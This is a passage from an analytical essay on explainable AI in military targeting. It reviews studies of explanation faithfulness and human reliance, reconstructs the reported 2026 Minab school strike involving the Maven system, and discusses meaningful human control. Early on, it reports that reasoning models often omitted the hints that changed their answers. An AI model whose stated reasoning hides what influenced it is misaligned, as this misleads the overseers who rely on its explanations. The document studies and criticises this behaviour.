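Even an exact attribution does not show whether the label was right, the data was current or the target was lawful. The people who labelled the training data may have counted fighters' relatives as fighters. The watched phone number may have passed to a new owner last month. The man may have moved three times because bombs destroyed his homes. In each case, the attributions on the original comparison would still be 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B.

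### Does the explanation match the calculation?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by how sensible it looks. A saliency map that highlights a stack of crates seems convincing, but the model may have relied on the shadow beside them.

One test of a saliency map is to blank out the pixels it marks as important and run the model again. If the map is faithful, the model's score should fall further than when researchers blank out the same number of pixels at random. But an image full of blank patches looks unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can change the score.

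Another test replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones. This erases what the model learned, so a faithful map should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, and that those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Researchers can also plant a fault, for example by adding a small mark to every training image of a tank, and check whether the explanation points to the mark.

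Researchers can test whether a language model's reasoning text discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the reasoning text 25 per cent of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the test shows how a misleading explanation could arise in a headquarters. Suppose an assistant calls the bakery a rocket store because an earlier message in its input did so. If its reasoning text lists only the lorries and the warm roof, the officer will think she has independent confirmation of the message.

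An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none because it can lead people to trust a model that is wrong. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which 41 participants saw a black-box model make wrong decisions. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation, although the decisions were the same.

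### A cause of the output and a lawful reason to attack

A faithful explanation gives the real causes of an output, but to attack a man lawfully, a commander needs grounds to believe that the man is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Calls to a watched number raise the man's score because people who made such calls were often labeled "fighter" in the training data. This is a correlation, and he may be a fighter's brother or landlord. Analysts would have to find out who uses the number and what the two men discussed before the calls could count as a reason to attack him.

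Sometimes the cause of an output is also a reason to believe it. If the map highlights a rocket launcher on the back of a lorry, it directs the officer to evidence she can look at and judge for herself. When the system has classified someone as a member of an armed group, the attribution usually directs her to another statistic instead.

Explanations are more useful for rejecting a target than for confirming one. If an explanation shows that a man's score comes mostly from his age, sex and district, a legal adviser can see that the nomination rests on facts that don't make anyone a lawful target. But the adviser can't conclude from a list of relevant-looking signals that a target is lawful, because the explanation covers only the information the model received. If nobody supplied the model with a street directory, an explanation of its output won't show that a building is a bakery. An explanation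 of why the software nominated a building also doesn't show how many civilians are inside, which a commander needs to know to judge proportionality.

### Experiments on explanations and decisions

Most experiments on whether explanations help people decide have used civilian volunteers. Haag combined the results of 27 articles in which participants chose between options with or without help. Participants who had AI predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than those who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who saw the prediction alone.

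A standard deviation measures how much participants' accuracy typically varies. It was about 11 percentage points in the experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one point. Even this may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies that Haag rated as most prone to bias, but only 0.05 in those rated least prone, where it could easily have been due to chance. Feature attributions did slightly better than examples or counterfactuals, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

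Alufaisan and colleagues, two of whom worked at the US Army's research laboratory, asked 300 people to judge from short descriptions whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Some participants received an AI prediction, some also received a rule explaining it, and some received neither. Predictions improved accuracy on the income task, but explanations made no significant difference on either task. Of the 200 people who had the AI's help, 14 did better than the AI, and only four of those 14 had seen explanations.

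Language models write explanations that are far more readable than these rules, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues gave 320 people AI predictions about incomes and exam results. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Accuracy barely differed between the groups. People who read the neutral explanations followed the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggested that readers of all three kinds of explanation followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and don't expect a very different result. They have not tested this on people.

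A small average effect of explanations can hide two larger effects that offset each other. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people judged the tone of texts or answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recounts that people performed better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

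In targeting, these two effects have unequal consequences. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, reviewers approve 85 per cent of the correct nominations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 90 per cent of the correct nominations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
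| Correct nominations approved | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 12 | 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 8 | 10 |

The reviewers make more correct decisions overall but also approve two more wrong targets. An army that measured only accuracy would consider the explanations an improvement.

Newer experiments vary in how much harm they find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance, so the gain is not evidence that they had learned to tell right advice from wrong. In *Can AI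 Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's wrong suggestions in about a third of cases and refused its right ones in about half. Written explanations seemed most convincing to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the suggestion was correct.

Explanations can lead even people with professional knowledge to rely on an AI too much. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 clinical participants on chest X-rays. For each image, they received the AI's finding alone or with a saliency map, a written explanation or both. The written explanations caused overreliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it. The map probably helped because it showed participants where to look, and they knew how to read an X-ray.

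*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) provides the best evidence that explanations can help people check an AI's output. Its explanations match patches of an image with patches of known examples, so that a user can compare a bird's beak or wing with that of the species the AI has named. These explanations helped users reject wrong labels, and on some tasks people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. An analyst could compare a vehicle's turret and wheels with those of a known tank in the same way, but she couldn't check a judgment about a person's loyalty like this, because loyalty has no visible parts to compare.

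### Soldiers and intelligence staff

Few studies have tested explanations on people who do military or intelligence work. The largest is *Black Box Warfare*, the Israeli experiment on approving strikes. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier on Security, "explainable AI" features made participants less averse to the algorithm and more thoughtful in evaluating its recommendations. A reader of the paper commented there that the second experiment gave participants three points of source data about each strike. Such data describe the target, so they are closer to ordinary intelligence and give reviewers more to check than a Shapley attribution, which describes the model.

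Less aversion doesn't mean reviewers catch more errors. The same reader noted that participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An explanation of the software's output doesn't reveal how vengefulness influences the person reading it.

In a study published by National Intelligence University (2023), a college for American intelligence staff, experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when they worked with more explainable AI agents. People who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept an agent's recommendations when these looked different each time. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so the stakes were far lower than in a strike. Still, the result fits the idea that an explanation helps people who already know enough to question it.

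An operator's time limits how much of an explanation she can use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people took longest to respond after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. An officer with ninety seconds per nomination would have to do all her reading within that time.

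An operator might gain more from knowing how uncertain a prediction is than from an explanation of it. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they saw a measure of uncertainty along with the prediction. But the measure has to match how often the model is right. If predictions scored at 0.9 are right only six times in ten, the score will mislead her as much as a bad explanation would.

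### Reasons or reliability

The case for requiring explanations in targeting starts from the commander's duty to verify. She has to weigh the software's output against other intelligence, and she can't do that without knowing what the output is based on. If an analyst tells her that a man often calls a watched number, and the software separately gives him a score of 0.9, she may think she has two pieces of evidence. But if the score rests mainly on the same calls, she has only one, and an attribution can show this. An explanation can therefore prevent this mistake even if it can't establish who the man is. This is a good reason to regret that negotiators dropped explainability from the UN text, although that text would not have covered software that only proposes targets.

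Nathan Wood, lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, is more sceptical. He does not oppose explainable AI, but he objects to exaggerated hopes for it. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so a requirement to explain it is irrelevant to them, and that most military systems with AI use fairly simple kinds that are easy to explain. For opaque systems, he expects explanations to help designers and troubleshooters much more than the people who deploy the systems. He thinks it matters more how well people and machines work together, and he warns that users may believe a system makes fewer mistakes because it is explainable.

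The experiments support Wood's warning about false confidence. His claim that most military AI is simple looks weaker now that armed forces use language models and programs that combine dozens of data sources. His focus on weapons also matters, because the user of an autonomous weapon can't study the reasons for an attack that the weapon has yet to choose, while the user of decision support has to judge a recommendation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and his co-authors make a similar distinction. They expect the problems of weapons with limited autonomy to be mostly about reliability and predictability, whereas decision support also affects how people think about a target.

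Others would put tested reliability first for every kind of system. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century because they knew it worked, though they didn't know how. On this view, an army should prefer an opaque model that is wrong in 2% of cases to an interpretable one that is wrong in 10%.

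This argument is convincing where tests can establish the truth. Engineers can sail known warships and ferries past a sensor and count its errors. The argument is less convincing for identifying fighters, because nobody has a dependable list of fighters to test the model against, and the enemy changes its behaviour once it learns what attracts attention. Drug testers don't face such an opponent. But an explanation can't replace the missing test, because it shows how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer was true. In such cases a commander needs evidence from outside the model, and if she can't get it, neither a good explanation nor a good test score is enough to justify an attack.

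### Before, during and after an operation

Explanations have been most clearly useful before deployment, when developers look for faults. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so the model learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before they saw which parts of each picture had determined the prediction, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

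This was a small experiment with an obvious fault, but it shows why developers are in a better position than operators. They can look at hundreds of explanations and notice a pattern. If they suspect that a model recognises tanks by the desert around them, they can test it on tanks in a forest, add new training images and test it again. If they are wrong, they lose an afternoon. Developers can also make a model's failures easier to anticipate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study of 25 people who understood a model better when its errors were less random.

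The evidence that explanations help during an operation is weaker. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) concludes from user studies that popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks for which researchers had developed them. It recommends looking beyond model explanations to other information relevant to the task. For the officer reviewing the warehouse, this might be the date of each image, the source of each fact and a list of what the software did not consult. A counterfactual would help her if it named something she could check in the time available, such as the number of lorries.

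After a strike, investigators again have time to test the system. If the army has kept the inputs and the version of the model, they can rerun the model and change one input at a time. They might find that the bakery's score falls below the threshold when they remove an outdated report of a nearby launch site. The fault would then lie with whoever left the report in the database, and the army could look for other nominations that relied on that report. If the score hardly changes, they would look at the training data instead. Some systems may be hard to analyse this way. Wood and colleagues warn that drone swarms could behave in ways so alien to people that reviews after an operation become more complicated.

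An explanation that investigators generate afterwards also doesn't show why the officer approved the strike. For that, they need a record of what was on her screen, how long she looked at it and what else she knew. The experiments described here measured people's decisions, not the success of investigations, so the case for using explanations in investigations is based more on reasoning than on trials.

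## What failed in the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. American targeting records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Software and several groups of people reportedly handled the target before the launch.

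Satellite images, video, witness accounts and lists of the dead show what stood on the site and what happened to it. The evidence about the American planning is weaker, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of the reported findings come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former officials spoke anonymously, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. "Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it. NDTV blames AI in its headline, but The New Indian Express, retelling the same investigation, writes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school.

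### The school and the outdated record

The school building was once inside an IRGC compound. The wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times. An IRGC naval installation remained less than 100 yards away. By 2017, according to NDTV, the school had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

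Officials told Bloomberg that intelligence analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analysts recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the primary military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether any analyst had recognised a school. This matters because a note about a playground should have stopped anyone from nominating the building, whereas a note about a new wall would only have been a reason to look again.

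NDTV also cites a June New York Times report that the people choosing targets had used seven-year-old satellite images in which no school appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because images seven years old at the time of the strike would date from about 2019, when the play markings were already there. The images may have been older than reported, they may have lacked detail, or officials may have failed to recognise the school. Newer images would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the other two.

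### More than 1,000 targets in a few days

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, a job that would normally have taken much longer. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

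Some officials apparently knew that the data was old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence on targets in Iran, and senior military officials reportedly ignored the warnings. If so, decision-makers had reason to distrust their target data in general, but the warnings don't show that anyone had doubts about the building in Minab.

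To handle so many targets, the planners used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Bloomberg's sources said Maven reduced work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helped his staff process vast quantities of information while people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

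The school strike did not slow Maven's spread. Military Times, citing Reuters, reports that in March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme of record and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

### What Maven and its language model did

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg cited unnamed people involved in the internal review who said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times. The company added that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Palantir did not deny in this reply that Maven had recommended the site.

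A recommendation could mean that Maven found the building in images and proposed it as a new target, in which case the software misidentified it. It could also mean that Maven highly ranked a site that the database already listed as an IRGC facility. The reported facts fit the second reading better. A clerk who copied IRGC sites from that database into a spreadsheet would have included the school too.

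Former military officials made a similar argument in March. According to Military Times, they told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame" and pointed to the stale data that people had supplied to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought the weapon had simply flown to the coordinates it was given.

This explanation leaves out how Maven may have affected the people using it. Officials said some Central Command personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, which Palantir says is not its responsibility. When no warning appeared, they may have assumed the data had passed a check. That would be automation bias by omission, which can happen even when the software works as intended. Maven's speed also made it practical to prepare a list that people had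 too little time to verify, though the administration set the deadline.

The language model's role in the strike is even less certain. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, which is embedded in Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The published accounts do not establish whether Claude ranked the Minab site or wrote anything about it. When journalists asked whether AI had played a role in the strike, Central Command declined to comment because of the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon a similar question and also asked whether a person had verified the target. If Claude drafted a justification, it probably relied on the database's classification of the site. A lawyer would then have read a fluent argument for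 attacking an IRGC facility that contained no new evidence that the building was an IRGC facility.

### The people who approved the target

According to The New Indian Express, intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), legal advisers and commanders reviewed the proposed target. Officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the target's classification as military remained high throughout. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If these accounts are right, the strike would have met a rule that a human must approve every target.

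Several reviews add little protection if they all depend on the same database entry. Suppose five reviewers each have a one in five chance of missing a wrong classification. If they check it independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if the last four trust the first, the chance is still one in five.

Legal review may have depended on the same entry. A lawyer who believes that a building is an IRGC facility will classify it as a military objective, and an estimate of civilian deaths based on that belief will count few or no children. Even a conscientious lawyer would then repeat the original mistake in applying both the distinction and proportionality tests.

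Specialists in reducing civilian harm, who might have asked different questions, did not review the site. Officials said Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. Politico reported that Hegseth had also cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to decisions about the team's role as well as to staff cuts.

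### The strike and the death toll

At least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it, according to Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties. Bloomberg's sources identified them as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Teachers were sending the children home because the war had begun, but many parents said they'd had half an hour's notice or less. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area.

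Estimates of the death toll have changed as families and officials identified the victims.

| Who counted | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | 11 March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 |
| Minab County prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old foetus |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157, including 123 children |
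| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children |

The Airwars count is the easiest to check because Airwars names every person in its minimum figure. The earlier figures look too high, since the prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 after investigators used DNA tests to identify many of the bodies.

President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence for this. Reuters reported that an initial US military investigation found American forces were probably responsible, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Airwars reports that the United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base.

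### The UN mission's legal finding

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the neighbouring IRGC compound. If this is right, the missiles were accurate and the target was misidentified. Matviyuk had suspected that the main problem was the school's proximity to a military target.

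The mission found that American forces were more than negligent in failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective. It found them reckless because they attacked while "aware of a substantial risk" that the building was civilian. News reports differ on the name of the crime. Reuters and the Associated Press describe an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The second description fits the mission's reasoning at least as well, because it says the missiles were directed at the school itself.

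The mission also says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Secondhand accounts of Bloomberg's investigation emphasise the old classification instead. Both could have played a part, but they would need different checks, because a building's use changes over years and a commander may leave within the hour. Even if he had been there, planners would have had to weigh the expected deaths of the children against the advantage of killing him.

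The finding is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school. Both he and the mission could be right, since people can act recklessly without intending to hit civilians.

### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 days after the attack, there was still no final accounting, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet,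 AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (see also Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

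Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". Without the report, the public can't tell who that commander would be in this case, or whether they knew how old the intelligence was.

### Would other safeguards have exposed the error?

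The following answers are inferences from the reported facts, because nobody has repeated the planning with other safeguards in place. Evidence from outside the targeting database would probably have exposed the error, but closer attention to what was already in the database probably would not have.

A longer review would have helped only if reviewers had used the time to check more than the images and records they already had. A recent, detailed satellite image would probably have shown the playground, and a search for schools in Minab would probably have found the school's website. Reviewers would then have needed an address or a map to match the school to the coordinates.

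The deadline alone did not make such a check impossible. If each target took 20 minutes to check, a list of 1,000 targets would require about 333 hours of work, which 14 analysts could finish in three eight-hour days. This assumes the military could spare 14 trained analysts that week.

An explanation of Maven's output might have made reviewers more confident in the mistake. It might have shown that the database listed an IRGC facility at the site and that a naval installation stood nearby, both of which would have been accurate even though the building was a school. However, an explanation could have helped if it had shown that the recommendation depended almost entirely on one database entry. A careful reviewer might then have asked when anyone had last checked that entry.

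A high confidence score would not have made that question unnecessary. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. An Air Force general blamed the training data. The Minab error apparently came from a database, not from training, but in both cases the people using the system needed to know about a problem with its data.

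A record of the data's age would have given reviewers a reason to doubt the classification. If the screen had shown that nobody had confirmed the site's use since before the wall went up, they could have asked for a new image. But if most entries were equally old, most would have carried the same warning, and hurried reviewers might have learned to ignore it. Senior officials had reportedly already ignored more general warnings.

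A rule that blocked approval until somebody had examined a recent image would have been stronger than a date on a screen. But it would have forced commanders to shorten the list or delay the attack, giving them a strong incentive to waive it. The database would also have to record when someone last observed the site separately from when someone last edited the entry. Otherwise a clerk could correct the spelling of "Minab" in 2025 and make a classification from 2012 look new.

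Connecting the two intelligence systems would have addressed the reported failure most directly. If the 2019 remarks had appeared beside the IRGC classification, reviewers would have seen that the site had changed. Somebody would still have had to investigate, and a team with hundreds of other targets to examine might not have followed up on a vague remark about construction.

The 2019 remarks also show why traceability may help investigators without helping the people who approve strikes. Because the remarks survived, people involved in the inquiry could use them years later to work out how the error had persisted. But the remarks apparently never reached anyone who could have removed the school from the list, and a record can prevent a strike only if it reaches the person making the decision in time.

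After the strike, Palantir built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a source in Bloomberg's report, quoted by Hindustan Times. These tools could catch a similar error if they compare the database with recent images, public maps or other intelligence systems, but not if they only recheck the same database, which would contain the same wrong classification. The tools could also encourage the overreliance that officials described, because Central Command staff would now have a better reason to expect Maven to find inconsistencies.

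More civilian-protection staff might well have found the school, because their job is to ask who lives, works or studies at a site. Ten specialists working twelve hours a day for three days would have had about 22 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, compared with about two minutes for a single specialist. The team could also have concentrated on buildings in or near towns and left isolated missile sites to others. But a larger team would have made no difference if commanders had still left it out of the review or disregarded its objections.

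### What the case can show about human review

The Minab strike shows that several groups of people can approve the wrong target without any known software malfunction, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose the first day's list had contained 100 civilian sites and reviewers had removed all but the school. Or suppose the school had been the only civilian site on the list. The public would see the same destroyed school in both cases, although the reviewers would have caught 99 per cent of the errors in the first and none in the second. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know which targets the reviewers rejected and what the other strikes hit.

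The case also can't show whether AI made the campaign more dangerous than one planned without it. Outdated records caused similar errors long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials said their databases had listed the embassy at an old address. A useful study would compare the share of targets that were wrong in campaigns with and without such software. It would also compare the total number of wrong targets, because a larger campaign with the same error rate hits more of them.

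## Can control exercised in advance preserve judgement and responsibility?

The people who approved the Minab strike did so shortly before it took place, but they apparently relied on a classification that others had made years earlier. Military ethicists disagree about whether a person must judge each use of force as it occurs or can make the necessary judgements beforehand, by deciding where a weapon may go, how long it may stay active and what it may attack.

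### The case for a decision at the moment of attack

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity that would normally be a war crime. He reads just war theory, the branch of ethics about when and how people may fight, as saying that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because its software has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources.

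Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do. The programmers built it to choose for itself, so they didn't control the choice and couldn't have predicted it. The officer who sent it didn't control the choice either, so blaming her would be unfair. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible. Later writers call this lack of a responsible party the responsibility gap.

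The argument depends on how independent the weapon is. If a commander sends a missile to attack anything shaped like a tank in a named valley, she can foresee roughly what it will hit, and Sparrow's reason for excusing her is much weaker. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, rejects the argument altogether. It says critics are incoherent when they describe a machine that makes genuine decisions but can't be responsible for them.

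Asaro (2012), *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He bases this duty on human rights and humanitarian principles, and his argument does not depend on finding someone to blame afterwards. He also regards human judgement as an implicit requirement of humanitarian law. On this view, a program that compares two numbers has not made the judgement that proportionality requires.

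Whether control exercised in advance meets Asaro's demand depends on what counts as a "case". If each missile impact is a case, a person must judge every one. But in humanitarian law, an "attack" can cover a larger operation made up of several strikes. A commander who has judged the whole operation could then claim to have met the demand, although she never saw the individual targets.

The argument from dignity, which concerns the people who are killed, holds that a human being should recognise what is at stake before taking a life, and that a machine matching sensor readings to a pattern can't do this. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, finds versions of this argument in the work of Asaro, the lawyer Christof Heyns and others. Heyns (2017) stresses that once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, its computers determine whom to attack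 and when.

Critics reply that a soldier killed by a shell fired from twenty kilometres away receives no such recognition either. Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity. A supporter could say that the gunner at least decided to shell that position because of the people in it, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there makes the same decision. The dignity argument therefore counts most against weapons that pick out individual people, for instance by their faces, and hardly at all against one that destroys an unmanned radar. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, moved some way towards this view. He granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings is stronger than critics had admitted, but still defended an objection based on respect for the enemy.

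### The case for limits set beforehand

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood (2026) quotes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons can include plain facts, such as the fact that an object is a tank. "Tracing" requires at least one person behind the system's actions to have a proper moral understanding of them.

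Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon. A planner who understood the weapon could satisfy the tracing condition a day before the attack, while an operator who approved a strike without that understanding would not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. They argue that these weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires and aren't flexible enough to adjust to everything morally relevant around them.

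Wood replies that the law does not expect any weapon to follow reasons. His example is a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, and a visitor with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat did not respond to the visitor's needs, but Wood says the owner still controlled it and forgot about his guest. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and uses it criminally.

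This use of "control" is coherent, but it makes control a weaker safeguard. If a user can be in control and grossly negligent at once, then proving that a weapon was under control does little to show whether civilians were safe. Wood accepts that such a user may still break the law.

He also draws on Merel Ekelhof's research on military targeting to argue that procedures, limits on deployment and targeting settings already spread control among many people. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see what it hits. Planners chose the target, lawyers reviewed it and somebody else may have entered the coordinates. The pilot releases the bomb but contributes little of the judgement. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, similarly warns that focusing on the human at the end of the process diverts attention from earlier stages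 such as preparing data. The Minab strike shows the risk of spreading control so widely, because each participant can assume that someone else has checked.

Wood's own argument turns on a distinction he takes from Sean Welsh, between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon will follow, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control is meaningful if people are in the policy loop. They can restrict a weapon in several ways:

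- Hardware: a drone with one grenade can't bring down a large building, and a weapon with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away.
- Time and place: a weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers should stay away from farmland and building sites, or operate there only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out.
- Target settings: the user can require several sensors to agree before an attack and can load a list of markings that the weapon must not strike.

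Wood describes a user who knows the weapon well enough to foresee and limit its effects as "extending her will" through it. He considers any demand for direct control over each attack a ban in disguise, since it would also rule out anti-missile systems that navies and armies have used for decades. Schraagen (2024) likewise argues that limits on a system's autonomy make meaningful control possible.

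Wood says this holds only if the user is competent and acts in good faith, and the weapon does not learn in the field. He adds that he is arguing only against the claim that nobody controls such weapons, not in favour of the weapons themselves.

Wood is more critical of decision-support software. A commander who launches a weapon she can't recall has to think about bystanders beforehand, because she will have no later chance to protect them. An officer who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer and may go along with it. Wood calls this "will-offloading", and describes people who defer like this as "meat-robots pressing buttons". On his account, an unsupervised weapon can therefore be under firmer human control than software whose every recommendation a human must approve.

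The comparison favours the weapon because it sets a careful commander against a careless officer. But a commander can copy the limits from last week's mission without thinking, and an officer can write down her own assessment before looking at the software's. Wood accepts that design and training affect how much people defer to software.

### One mission and one changed fact

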